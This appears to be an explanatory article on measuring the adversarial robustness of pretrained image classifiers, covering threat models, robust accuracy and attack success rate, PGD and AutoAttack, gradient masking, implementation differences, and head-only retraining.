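# Measuring the adversarial robustness of pretrained image classifiers, and when the results generalise

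## What an evaluation of a pretrained classifier measures

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph one label from a fixed list. Its adversarial robustness is how well it keeps picking the right label when someone slightly changes the photograph to make the classifier fail. Researchers estimate this by searching for such changes to a set of test images and counting how many images the classifier still labels correctly. The count depends on both the classifier and many decisions about the test.

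Nearly all current image classifiers are neural networks, and most people download a pretrained one rather than train their own from scratch. Someone else has already fitted the pretrained network's weights (numerical parameters) to a large collection of labelled images, usually ImageNet. ImageNet has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and another 50,000 validation photographs that in practice serve as the test set.

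Such a network has two parts. The backbone turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers, the feature vector $\phi(x)$. The head, the final layer, turns the feature vector into one score per class. These scores are the logits, and the class with the highest logit becomes the answer. With a linear head, which has a weight matrix $W$ and an offset $b$,

$$z(x) = W\phi(x) + b, \qquad \text{label}(x) = \arg\max_k z_k(x).$$

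Replacing the head takes little compute. Someone who wants to sort ten kinds of flower can freeze the backbone and train a ten-row $W$ to replace the thousand-row one, which is called head-only retraining. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) used the same method because a few of the models it compared had no ImageNet classifier. Each of these models was given a linear head on its frozen features, and only that head was trained.

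### One image and one budget

*Introduction to adversarial robustness*, a set of course notes, gives a common teaching example. ResNet-50, a widely used network with 50 layers, labels a photograph of a pig "hog". An attacker may then alter the photograph, but may not change any colour value of any pixel by more than 4/255. Image files store each red, green and blue value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker can raise or lower each value by up to four, which a human viewer will hardly notice. But an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 such values, and the attacker chooses all the changes together, following the gradient of the network's error. After thirty gradient steps, with no value changed by more than 2/255, the network labels the pig "wombat" with high confidence. The altered photograph is called an adversarial example.

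The limit of 4/255 is the perturbation budget, written $\varepsilon$. Here it limits the maximum norm (or $\ell_\infty$ norm) of the change $\delta$, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. The attacker may therefore use any $\delta$ in the set $\Delta = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon\}$.

An evaluation also needs to state its pixel scale. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) gives distances on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.031 corresponds to 8/256. The perturbation should be added to the image before the pixel values are rescaled. Most pipelines rescale them before the first layer, dividing by a standard deviation of about 0.225 for ImageNet, so a researcher who adds 4/255 after that step allows the attacker only about 0.9/255 on the original pixel scale.

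A budget is one part of a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, may do and knows. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. The attacker may want any wrong label or a particular one. Athalye and colleagues chose particular labels for their ImageNet attacks because mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman may not mean much. Evaluations usually assume a white-box attack, in which the attacker has the model's weights and gradients. A model that withstands every white-box attack also withstands an attacker who knows less, but the reverse does not hold.

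Much of the field follows the conventions of a public benchmark, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020). *RobustBench* assumes white-box access and sets the maximum-norm budget at 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset of very small images. It relies on these budgets being small enough that the true label should stay the same.

### Robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under every allowed change. For $n$ images $x_i$ with true labels $y_i$,

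$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{\delta \in \Delta} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{label}(x_i + \delta) = y_i\big],$$

where the bracket is worth 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong. Inside the sum stands a worst case: one bad $\delta$ among all the possible ones sinks the image. Across images the formula takes an ordinary average.

Testing a classifier with random noise does not measure its worst-case robustness. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure, whereas an attacker deliberately searches for it.

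Nobody can compute $R$ exactly for a network of realistic size, so researchers run an attack and count the images that are still classified correctly. A successful attack proves that the classifier is not robust on that image, but a failed one may only mean that the attack was too weak. The measured figure is therefore an upper bound on $R$, and how close it is to $R$ depends on the attack. The customary choice is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks.

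Robust accuracy varies greatly with how a model was trained. A standard model, one trained without adversarial examples, usually has almost no robust accuracy at these budgets. RobustBench lists one with 94.78% clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images) and 0.00% robust accuracy. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of nearly all models without special robustness to below 10%. Scores this low are too close together to rank the models, so the study used weaker attacks for its main comparison. Most models with substantial robust accuracy have been trained on adversarial examples, a method called adversarial training.

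### Attack success rate, and why it can reverse a ranking

Many papers instead report the attack success rate, which is the share of initially correctly classified images that the attack turns into errors. Zimmerli and colleagues define it this way, but usage varies. Carlini and colleagues note that some papers count any change of label as a success, even if the original label was wrong.

With the stricter definition, a short calculation ties the two measures together. Let the model classify $c$ of the $n$ images correctly before the attack, and let the attack break $s$ of those. Then

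$$R = \frac{c-s}{n} = \frac{c}{n}\left(1 - \frac{s}{c}\right) = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{attack success rate}).$$

This requires that unmodified images the model misclassifies count as failures. They do under the definition of $R$, because the allowed changes include leaving the image as it is.

The identity can fail if a researcher manipulates every image, including those the classifier already gets wrong, and measures accuracy on the results. If the manipulation turns $r$ wrong answers into right ones, the accuracy is $(c-s+r)/n$, and a success rate calculated from the two accuracies is too low by $r/c$. Zimmerli and colleagues compared success rates estimated from accuracies with the actual ones over 36 models and 19 attacks, and found the estimates 3.09 percentage points too low on average. Their attacks were manipulations such as geometric masks and image corruptions,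 with no norm limit, so the size of the error may differ for gradient attacks.

Now take two models and 100 images. Model A classifies 80 correctly and 40 of those survive the attack, so it has 80% clean accuracy, 40% robust accuracy and a 50% attack success rate. Model B classifies 60 correctly and 36 survive: 60% clean, 36% robust, 40% attack success. A is ahead on robust accuracy and B is ahead on attack success rate, from the same experiment and with no error anywhere. In general, A leads on robust accuracy and trails on attack success rate exactly when

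$$1 < \frac{R_A}{R_B} < \frac{C_A}{C_B},$$

where $C$ stands for clean accuracy. Here the two ratios are 1.11 and 1.33.

Robust accuracy is the safer main figure for comparing models, because it is calculated over the same 100 images for both. The attack success rate excludes the images each model misclassified before the attack, which can make the weaker model look more robust. Suppose B's 60 correct images all lie among A's 80, and the 40 that A still classifies correctly after the attack all lie among B's 60. On the 60 shared images, the attack succeeds on 20 for A (33%) and 24 for B (40%), so A does better. B's overall advantage came entirely from 20 other images, which A classified correctly until they were attacked and B misclassified from the start. The success rate does measure how fragile a model's correct answers are, but readers can calculate it from clean and robust accuracy,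 and they can't recover either accuracy from the success rate alone.

Robust models do show the kind of differences in clean accuracy that cause such reversals. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) tabulates the 30 ImageNet models in RobustBench, which average 73.12% clean accuracy and 46.69% robust accuracy. Their clean accuracy averages 8.5 points below that of standard models with the same architecture, but individual models range from 20.5 points below to 0.4 above.

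However, the measures often agree. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports clean accuracy and robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 for four adversarially trained models on the same 1,000 ImageNet images. The last column below follows from the identity.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
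|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 42.2% | 40.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 49.7% | 33.5% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 60.1% | 23.7% |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% | 21.8% |

The order is the same in every column, since the models with better clean accuracy also lose fewer images to the attack.

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) put a new kind of head on published robust models. Two of the resulting models rank differently on robust accuracy and attack success rate, though only narrowly. The first has 78.0% clean and 60.6% robust accuracy, and the second has 76.1% and 60.5%. The first model's lead in robust accuracy is a tenth of a point, about 5 images out of 5,000, which is too small to call it more robust. The second has a lower attack success rate, 20.5% against 22.3%, almost entirely because its clean accuracy is lower.

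### The choices behind the number

Anyone who evaluates a pretrained classifier has to settle at least the following:

- the threat model, including the norm, the budget and the attacker's knowledge;
- the attack, and how many steps it may take;
- which pretrained models to compare;
- whether each keeps its original head or gets a new one, and how to train the new one;
- which classes to keep, all thousand or, say, ten;
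- which test images to attack;
- the summary statistic, which may be either of the two above or, as Carlini and colleagues mention, the average or median size of the smallest change that causes an error.

The compute required affects nearly all of these. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) measures an attack's compute by counting forward passes through the network, which give the logits, and backward passes, which give the gradient. Measuring clean accuracy takes one forward pass per image, or 50,000 for the whole ImageNet validation set. An attack of 100 gradient steps takes roughly 200 passes per image, or ten million per model for the same set. AutoAttack runs several attacks in sequence, each on the images the model still classifies correctly.

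The compute needed for the attacks is proportional to the number of models times the number of images times the passes per image, so reductions in these multiply. Using a fiftieth of the images and 40% of the steps leaves less than 1% of the compute. Retraining only the head reduces training compute, and using a small subset of classes reduces both the training and the number of images to attack. A researcher with one graphics card can easily end up doing several of these at once.

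Researchers have long scaled down their evaluations on ImageNet. In 2018 Athalye and colleagues attacked the entire CIFAR-10 test set but only 1,000 random ImageNet images, and *Adversarial Frontiers* still uses 1,000 images per model and norm, with ten ImageNet models. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* made more reductions at once, citing limited computing resources as a reason. It trained only the new classifier on frozen backbones, attacked 5,000 ImageNet images, cut the attack from 100 steps to 40, dropped one component of AutoAttack as ineffective, and tested four ImageNet models. The paper estimates that these choices put its robust accuracies about half a point above the public leaderboard's. That difference is small if the estimate holds for every model. But when two papers differ in five such choices and also in their results, a reader can't tell which choice is responsible.

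### Three claims that a result might support

The table of four models can serve three quite different claims, and they need different evidence.

The narrowest claim is about how these weights perform on these images, so it involves no generalisation. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, Swin-L still classified 623 of the 1,000 images correctly, and ResNet-101 classified 422. The only open question is whether a better attack would lower either count.

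A claim about Swin-L's robustness on ImageNet photographs in general has to cover photographs that nobody attacked. Reznik and colleagues used a random sample of the validation set, which justifies generalising to those photographs, within a sampling error that can be calculated. Images picked by hand, or because they were easy for one of the models, would not justify it. Better attacks or proofs can't replace random sampling. Carlini and colleagues point out that even a mathematical proof of robustness generally covers only the specific images it was carried out on.

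Readers usually want to know whether one kind of model is more robust than another, such as transformers, which relate patches of the image to one another, or convolutional networks, which slide small filters across it. Swin-L, a transformer, beats ResNet-101, a convolutional network, by 20.1 points, but ConvNeXt-L, which is convolutional, beats ViT-B/16, a transformer, by 10.4. Swin-L also has more than four times as many weights as ResNet-101, which had a shorter training schedule, a different optimiser and weaker augmentation (random alteration of the training images). Attacking all 50,000 validation images would make the four robust accuracies more precise, but it wouldn't help answer this question because the evidence would still come from only four models.

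Published conclusions are often of this widest kind. Zimmerli and colleagues conclude that ten times more training data lowers the attack success rate by about 3.2 points. The sample for that claim is their 36 models, regardless of how many images each one classified. In *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models*, John and Behmanush (2026) offer general guidance on choosing a pretrained model after testing three, and report that limited computing power kept them from testing all the models they had planned to.

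## How the attack determines the measured robustness

Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true value and can be far above it. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tested 49 published models again with AutoAttack. They found many adversarial examples that the original attacks had missed, and measured a lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one model. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 of the models and more than 30 for 8.

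Only a proof can set a lower bound on a model's true robust accuracy. One model in that collection, a classifier of handwritten digits, has a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32%, and AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, so the true value lies between the two. Pretrained ImageNet classifiers don't usually have a guarantee nearly as tight, so their robustness has to be estimated from attacks alone.

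### One gradient step or many

Gradient attacks change the image to raise a loss, a number that grows as the classifier gets closer to a mistake. The loss is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to the true class. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image has one entry per pixel value. The loss rises when a pixel value with a positive entry is raised or one with a negative entry is lowered.

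*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced the simplest attack of this kind, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big).$$

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses the gradient of the loss at the original image to move every pixel value by the whole budget in the direction that raises the loss. If the loss were a linear function of the pixels, no other change within the budget could raise it more. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples", which introduced FGSM, argued that networks are close enough to linear for this to work, and one of the networks it tested misclassified 89.4% of the images altered this way. But the gradient describes the loss only near the original image, and may no longer show which changes raise the loss once every value has moved by the full budget. Carlini and colleagues advise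 against relying on FGSM alone, because weak forms of adversarial training can distort the gradient near each image enough to make FGSM fail without making the network resist stronger attacks.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi\big(x_k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_k, y))\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ clips each value back into the budget and the valid pixel range. The attack usually starts from a random point within the budget. If it instead starts from the unaltered image and takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$, it is the same as FGSM.

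Here is one PGD step for three pixel values, with a budget of 4 and a step size of 2 on the scale from 0 to 255:

| Original value | Before the step | Gradient | After the step | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 103 | 0.0003 | 105 | 104 |
| 200 | 198 | −0.02 | 196 | 196 |
| 254 | 255 | 0.5 | 257 | 255 |

The first value stops at the edge of its budget, which allows 96 to 104, and the third stops at the top of the pixel scale. The size of a gradient entry doesn't affect the step, so an entry of 0.0003 moves its pixel value as far as an entry of 0.5. An entry of exactly zero doesn't move its pixel value at all, which is how PGD can fail completely.

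### When the gradient vanishes

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities, $p_k = e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, and with it the gradient of the cross-entropy works out as

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i.$$

When the classifier gives the correct class a probability $p_y$ close to 1, every other $p_i$ is close to 0, so the whole gradient is small. PGD uses only the signs of the gradient's components, so this is a problem only when the computer rounds the gradient to zero.

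Multiplying the head's weights $W$ and offset $b$ by ten makes every logit ten times as large but keeps their order the same. The classifier therefore gives every image, altered or not, the same label as before, and its true robust accuracy does not change.

An image might have logits 14, 2 and 1, the first belonging to the true class. Before the multiplication, the two rival classes have probabilities of about $6 \times 10^{-6}$ and $2 \times 10^{-6}$, which are large enough to give PGD a usable gradient. Afterwards the logits are 140, 20 and 10, and the larger rival probability is about $8 \times 10^{-53}$. Single-precision arithmetic, the default in most deep learning software, cannot represent positive numbers below about $1.4 \times 10^{-45}$. Both rival probabilities are therefore stored as zero, $p_y$ rounds to exactly 1, and every entry of the gradient is zero. PGD then stays at its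 random starting point however many steps it runs, and the researcher counts the image as robust unless that starting point already fools the classifier.

With the enlarged head, this happens to every image whose margin over its nearest rival was above roughly 10.4 before the multiplication. The gradient already loses its first term at an enlarged margin of about 17, because $p_y$ rounds to 1. PGD then raises the rival logits without directly lowering the true one.

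Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 defence whose original logits made almost every gradient entry zero, so 100 steps of PGD barely lowered its accuracy. Dividing the logits by a constant made the same attack work. Even Auto-PGD, their improved version of PGD, lowered accuracy only from 81.30% on clean images to 79.67% when it used the cross-entropy loss. The complete AutoAttack lowered it to 40.22%.

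A classifier can get into this state unintentionally. The scale of the logits depends on the head's training time and settings, so a researcher who trains new heads for several backbones may give each a different scale without noticing.

### A loss that ignores scale

An attacker can avoid the softmax by using the negative of the margin, $\max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y$, as the loss. This margin loss still grows and shrinks with the logits, though, so an extreme scale could in principle cause trouble again. Croce and Hein divide the margin loss by another difference between logits, which gives the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss:

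$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{\max_{k \neq y} z_k - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. For the image above it is $-12/13$, or about −0.92. After the multiplication it is $-120/130$, the same number. The factor of ten always cancels, and so does any constant added to all the logits. Because the two versions of the head have the same DLR loss at every image, they also have the same gradient, and apart from rounding PGD takes the same steps against both. The formula does need a third-ranked class, so it is undefined for a two-class problem.

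The choice of loss affects measured robustness on more than a few pathological models. Over 43 models trained to resist maximum-norm attacks, Auto-PGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.00% with the cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with the DLR loss. Replacing a well-tuned ordinary PGD with Auto-PGD, with the same loss, lowered the average by only one or two points. The margin and DLR losses are close on average, but on individual models the margin loss left robust accuracy up to 21 points higher than the DLR loss did, and never more than 5 points lower.

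### AutoAttack

The result of ordinary PGD also depends heavily on the step size, which the user must choose. Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 steps with seven different step sizes and found that the loss tended to level off early at a poor value, so a large number of steps is weak evidence of a strong attack. Auto-PGD adjusts the step size itself, so the user chooses only the number of steps. It starts with a step of $2\varepsilon$, wide enough to cross the whole range of allowed perturbations. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss has stopped improving. After halving, it continues from the best image found so far.

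AutoAttack combines two versions of Auto-PGD with two older attacks, and all their settings are fixed:

- **Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy** takes 100 steps towards any wrong label. It is the cheapest of the four, and also the one that saturation disables.
- **Auto-PGD on a targeted DLR loss** takes 100 steps towards each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. Aiming at one class at a time usually works better than aiming at any wrong label: on CIFAR and ImageNet models it gave a lower robust accuracy in 35 of 36 comparisons.
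- **FAB**, also aimed at nine classes, looks for the smallest change that alters the label, whereas Auto-PGD looks for the highest loss within the budget.
- **Square Attack** makes random changes and keeps those that bring the classifier closer to an error, for up to 5,000 tries. It uses logits but no gradients, so a vanished gradient doesn't affect it.

An image counts as robust only if none of the four attacks in AutoAttack makes the model misclassify it. Testing such an image takes about 2,000 passes through the network for the Auto-PGD runs and another 5,000 for Square Attack, plus the passes for FAB. The most robust models therefore take the most computation to test.

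Croce and Hein also give the robust accuracy under each attack separately. These four models, with all figures in per cent, show why they combined different kinds of attack:

| Model | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Original claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained, ImageNet | 63.4 | 31.0 | 27.7 | 28.4 | 46.8 | 27.6 | 33.4 |
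| The saturated CIFAR-10 model | 81.3 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 | 43.2 |
| Another CIFAR-10 defence from 2020 | 93.5 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 31.4 |
| k-winners-take-all, CIFAR-10 | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 52.4 |

On the ImageNet network, the targeted DLR attack alone gives a measured robustness within a tenth of a point of the result from all four attacks together. On more unusual models, any of the other three can fail almost completely. The worst shortfall against the best single attack was 89 points for the cross-entropy attack, 70 for Square Attack, 59 for FAB and no more than 12 for the targeted DLR attack.

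A weak attack also distorts rankings, because it overestimates some models' robustness more than others'. Under the cross-entropy attack alone, one CIFAR-10 model in the collection had 71.4% accuracy and another had 61.7%. Under the full AutoAttack, the first fell to 36.5% and the second to 59.5%.

### Hidden gradients and attacks designed for one defence

Many defences have hidden their gradients, either deliberately or as a side effect of their design. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, whose creators claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on gradients that an attacker could not use directly. New attacks reduced accuracy to between 0% and 9% for six of these and to 55% for the seventh. Ordinary adversarial training, also among the nine, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the attacks did not contradict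 its creators' claims.

The attackers needed a different method for each way of hiding the gradient. Some defences first clean the image with a step that has no usable derivative. Because the cleaned image is nearly identical to the original, an attacker can apply the real cleaning step on the forward pass and treat it as if it did nothing on the backward pass. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but good enough over many attack steps. Other defences transform the image at random, which makes any single gradient unreliable, so the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. Still others run a long optimisation on the image before classifying it, and the gradient vanishes or explodes as it passes back through the many optimisation steps. The attacker can avoid those steps by searching only among images that the optimisation would leave unchanged.

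After these results, researchers who proposed a defence began to test it with adaptive attacks, which are designed for that particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) substantially reduced the accuracy of thirteen newer defences, even though nearly all of them had been through adaptive tests. They needed no new techniques, but no single attack worked on all thirteen, so they had to work out which part of each defence was stopping the usual attacks. One defence passed its output through $\log(\exp(y))$, which is mathematically equal to $y$ but made the gradients numerically unstable. The defence failed once they removed this step.

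Another of the thirteen was k-winners-take-all, the last model in the table above. In each layer it keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values survive, so the loss changes in jumps that the gradient at that image doesn't capture. The defence's creators had tested it with attacks of 20 to 40 steps. Tramèr and colleagues estimated the average gradient around each image from 20,000 random perturbations and followed it for 100 steps. This reduced an adversarially trained version's accuracy under attack from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%.

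AutoAttack had left a k-winners-take-all model at 18.5%. The two groups may have tested different trained copies, since the claims they quote differ slightly, but the gap suggests that even AutoAttack can be quite inaccurate on an unusual model. Croce and Hein themselves present it as a minimum test for new defences. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) tries to improve on AutoAttack by choosing the combination of attacks automatically. It also notes that the RobustBench leaderboard lists the best known accuracy of each model beside AutoAttack's figure. An automatically chosen combination is still a general-purpose attack, so Tramèr and colleagues' argument also applies to it.

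An ordinary pretrained network with a linear head contains none of these mechanisms, so AutoAttack's estimate of its robustness is probably close to the true value. The evidence for this is indirect. On most adversarially trained networks, the targeted DLR attack and FAB give robust accuracies within about one percentage point of each other, even though they work quite differently.

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu et al., 2026) reports 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for a network trained without adversarial examples. Ordinary networks trained this way score close to zero in such tests, so the result would be remarkable, but it warrants more caution. The network's units act like coupled oscillators that start from random states. The researchers therefore used AutoAttack's variant for randomised models and averaged each gradient over 20 draws. They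 also tried Square Attack, transfer attacks (computed on a different network) and PGD with up to 100 steps.

This is a serious set of tests, but the variant for randomised models, as Croce and Hein describe it, omits FAB and targeted attacks and gives Square Attack only 1,000 queries. Athalye and colleagues also list random states and repeated internal updates as causes of unreliable gradients. Given how the earlier defences fared, the figure needs to be checked with an independent attack designed for the oscillators before anyone relies on it.

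### Differences between implementations

Two implementations of the same attack, such as Auto-PGD, may be rather different programs. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks, taken from six software libraries and from the inventors' own code. It tested them on five CIFAR-10 networks, then dropped some of the weaker implementations and tested the rest on four ImageNet networks with 5,000 images.

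To compare attacks fairly, AttackBench gives each one the same compute. It counts every forward and backward pass and stops the attack at a total of 2,000 per image, which is 1,000 steps for an attack like PGD. It counts passes rather than steps because some attacks restart several times or tune their own settings as they run. It also saves the best adversarial example found before the attack stops, because many implementations return the last one even when an earlier one was better.

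The benchmark's score, called optimality, covers all budgets at once. Robust accuracy starts at the clean accuracy $\rho$ when the budget is zero and falls as the budget grows, and a better attack makes it fall faster, leaving a smaller area under the curve. Nobody knows the best possible curve. As a stand-in, AttackBench takes for each image the smallest successful change that any of the attacks found. Let $\varepsilon_0$ be the budget at which this combined attack has broken every image, $A_*$ the area under its curve up to that point, and $A_a$ the area for attack $a$. Then

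$$\text{optimality} = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A_a}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A_*}.$$

An attack that never succeeds has area $\rho\,\varepsilon_0$ and scores 0, while one that matches the combined attack on every image scores 1. For example, if $\rho = 0.8$, $\varepsilon_0 = 10$, $A_a = 4$ and $A_* = 3$, the optimality is $(8-4)/(8-3) = 0.8$. The attack's final score on each dataset is its average optimality over the networks.

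On CIFAR-10 with the maximum norm, targeted Auto-PGD scored 97.6% and FGSM scored 62.9%. On ImageNet, targeted Auto-PGD scored 99.2%. No attack scored 100%, which supports combining several attacks.

Versions of the same attack sometimes differed more than different attacks did. For changes measured by the sum of their absolute sizes (the $\ell_1$ norm), Auto-PGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in its original code and about 26% in a library called ART. ART defaulted to five random starts instead of one, which used up the allowed passes before the attack could try smaller budgets. On ImageNet with the maximum norm, the original code scored only 39.1%, against 97% for a library called AdvLib. The original code used the cross-entropy loss and AdvLib used the DLR loss, which probably explains at least part of the gap, although Cinà and colleagues don't show how much.

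These scores don't translate directly into errors in robust accuracy. Auto-PGD works at one budget at a time, so the benchmark had to add a search over budgets. An evaluation at 4/255 with the inventors' code could be much better than you would expect from the 39.1% score. Even so, "we used Auto-PGD" isn't a full description of an attack, because readers also need to know the library, the loss and the number of restarts. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), a shorter account by some of the same researchers, recommends checking an implementation carefully before using it to evaluate a model.

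### Checks for a failed attack

A few inexpensive tests catch many of these failures. Most of the following come from a checklist by Carlini and colleagues.

- **More steps should never help the model.** With the same starting point and step size, the first 50 steps of a 100-step PGD run are identical to a 50-step run, so robust accuracy can only fall or stay the same. If it rises, the program is probably keeping the last image instead of any successful one. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking that twice as many steps no longer raise the attack success rate. (Auto-PGD plans its step sizes from the total number of steps, so with it a few images may go the other way.)
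- **PGD should beat FGSM.** If it doesn't, PGD has probably got stuck.
- **Gradient attacks should beat random noise and gradient-free attacks.** For noise, the checklist suggests at least 10,000 random draws per image. The comparison should be made image by image as well as on average.
- **A budget near zero should return the clean accuracy.** A lower figure points to a bug, for example attack code that feeds images to the model on the wrong pixel scale.
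- **A very large budget should drive accuracy to chance or below.** At 128/255 an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The classifier has to give all of them one label, which is right for at most 10% of the images if there are ten equally common classes. At 255/255 the attacker can substitute any image at all, and accuracy should reach zero.

The comparison with gradient-free attacks would have shown that the robustness of all three CIFAR-10 models in the table above was overestimated. Their accuracy was 20 to 54 points lower under Square Attack than under Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy. A small difference is weaker evidence, since Square Attack also did slightly better than the gradient attacks on most of the handwritten-digit models, including ordinary adversarially trained ones. Random noise can also reveal problems. Tramèr and colleagues used it to bring one digit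 classifier below 50% accuracy with a few thousand trials per image, and then noticed that its scores varied so much from run to run that it sometimes misclassified unaltered images.

Carlini and colleagues warn that a completely ineffective defence could still pass every test on their list. The head with its weights multiplied by ten would pass at least the first one, because PGD does no better with ten thousand steps than with ten, as if the attack had converged. Square Attack should expose the problem. Dividing all the logits by ten or a hundred and rerunning PGD should also expose it, because the division can't change the true robustness, so any difference in the result must come from the attack.

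## What retraining only the final layer changes

Even a perfect attack measures only the robustness of the whole network. In head-only retraining, the backbone comes from someone else's long training run, while the researcher trains a new head and chooses its images, training time and settings. Anyone using this method to compare backbones needs to know how much of the robust accuracy comes from each part.

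### The procedure

Retraining only the final layer keeps the backbone's weights fixed, but many backbones contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale their inputs using running averages. The researcher must also freeze those averages, or the features will drift during training.

Training the head on clean images is fast. Since the backbone never changes, the researcher can compute each image's feature vector once, store it, and fit the head to the stored vectors. This rules out random augmentation, because every altered copy of an image has its own feature vector. Training the head on adversarial images takes far longer, because for every batch the researcher attacks the full network, including the current head, and then updates the head on the altered images.

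Zhao and Bagchi (2025), in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, report training times for a Swin transformer on Caltech256, a dataset of object photographs. Retraining only the final layer for forty passes through the training set took 0.71 hours on clean images and 11.98 hours against seven-step PGD. Full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, took 2.26 and 13.50 hours. Retraining only the final layer therefore saved about two thirds of the time with clean images but only about a tenth with adversarial ones.

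The evaluation should attack the whole network, from pixels to logits. This is possible even with frozen layers, because the gradient with respect to the image still passes through them. But deep learning software can skip gradient calculations for frozen layers, and if a researcher leaves that setting on after training, a gradient-based attack can't compute the gradient with respect to the pixels.

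With small images, the researcher must also decide whether the attacker alters the original image or an enlarged copy. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels and an ImageNet backbone usually expects about 224 by 224, so the researcher enlarges the image first. An attacker controls 3,072 values in the original and 150,528 in the enlarged copy. *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (Hua, Gu and colleagues, 2024) treats the enlargement as part of the model, so the attacker can alter only the original pixels.

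The size to which images are enlarged also affects measured robustness. Nern, Raj and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, put a CIFAR-10 head on a robust ImageNet backbone and measured 16% robust accuracy at 1/255 with images enlarged to 256 pixels a side. Enlarging them to only 128 pixels a side raised robust accuracy to 57% but lowered clean accuracy from 92% to 86%. They seem to have attacked the enlarged images, so part of the gain in robustness may come from the attacker having a quarter as many values to change.

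### Attacking the backbone on its own

An attacker can also ignore the head and look for the allowed change that moves the feature vector furthest:

$$D(x) = \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \|\phi(x+\delta) - \phi(x)\|_2,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_2$ is the ordinary length of a vector. This needs no labels and no choice of classes, so a researcher can run it before deciding on a task. Nern and colleagues average $D$ over a set of images and call the result the adversarial sensitivity score.

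The score measures how far the features move, so it can't be used to estimate how many images the finished classifier will get wrong. The features may move a long way in a direction that doesn't affect the head's output. An attack through the head searches only for movement that changes the label, so it does estimate robust accuracy, but only for that head.

A short derivation connects the two. Let $w_k$ be the row of $W$ for class $k$. The margin of the true class $y$ over a rival $j$ is

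$$m_j(x) = (w_y - w_j)\cdot\phi(x) + b_y - b_j.$$

When the attacker adds $\delta$ to the image, the offsets stay the same and the margin becomes

$$m_j(x+\delta) = m_j(x) + (w_y - w_j)\cdot\big(\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x)\big) \;\ge\; m_j(x) - \|w_y - w_j\|_2\, D(x).$$

The inequality holds because a dot product can never be lower than minus the product of the two lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). The label therefore can't change if, for every rival $j$,

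$$\frac{m_j(x)}{\|w_y - w_j\|_2} > D(x).$$

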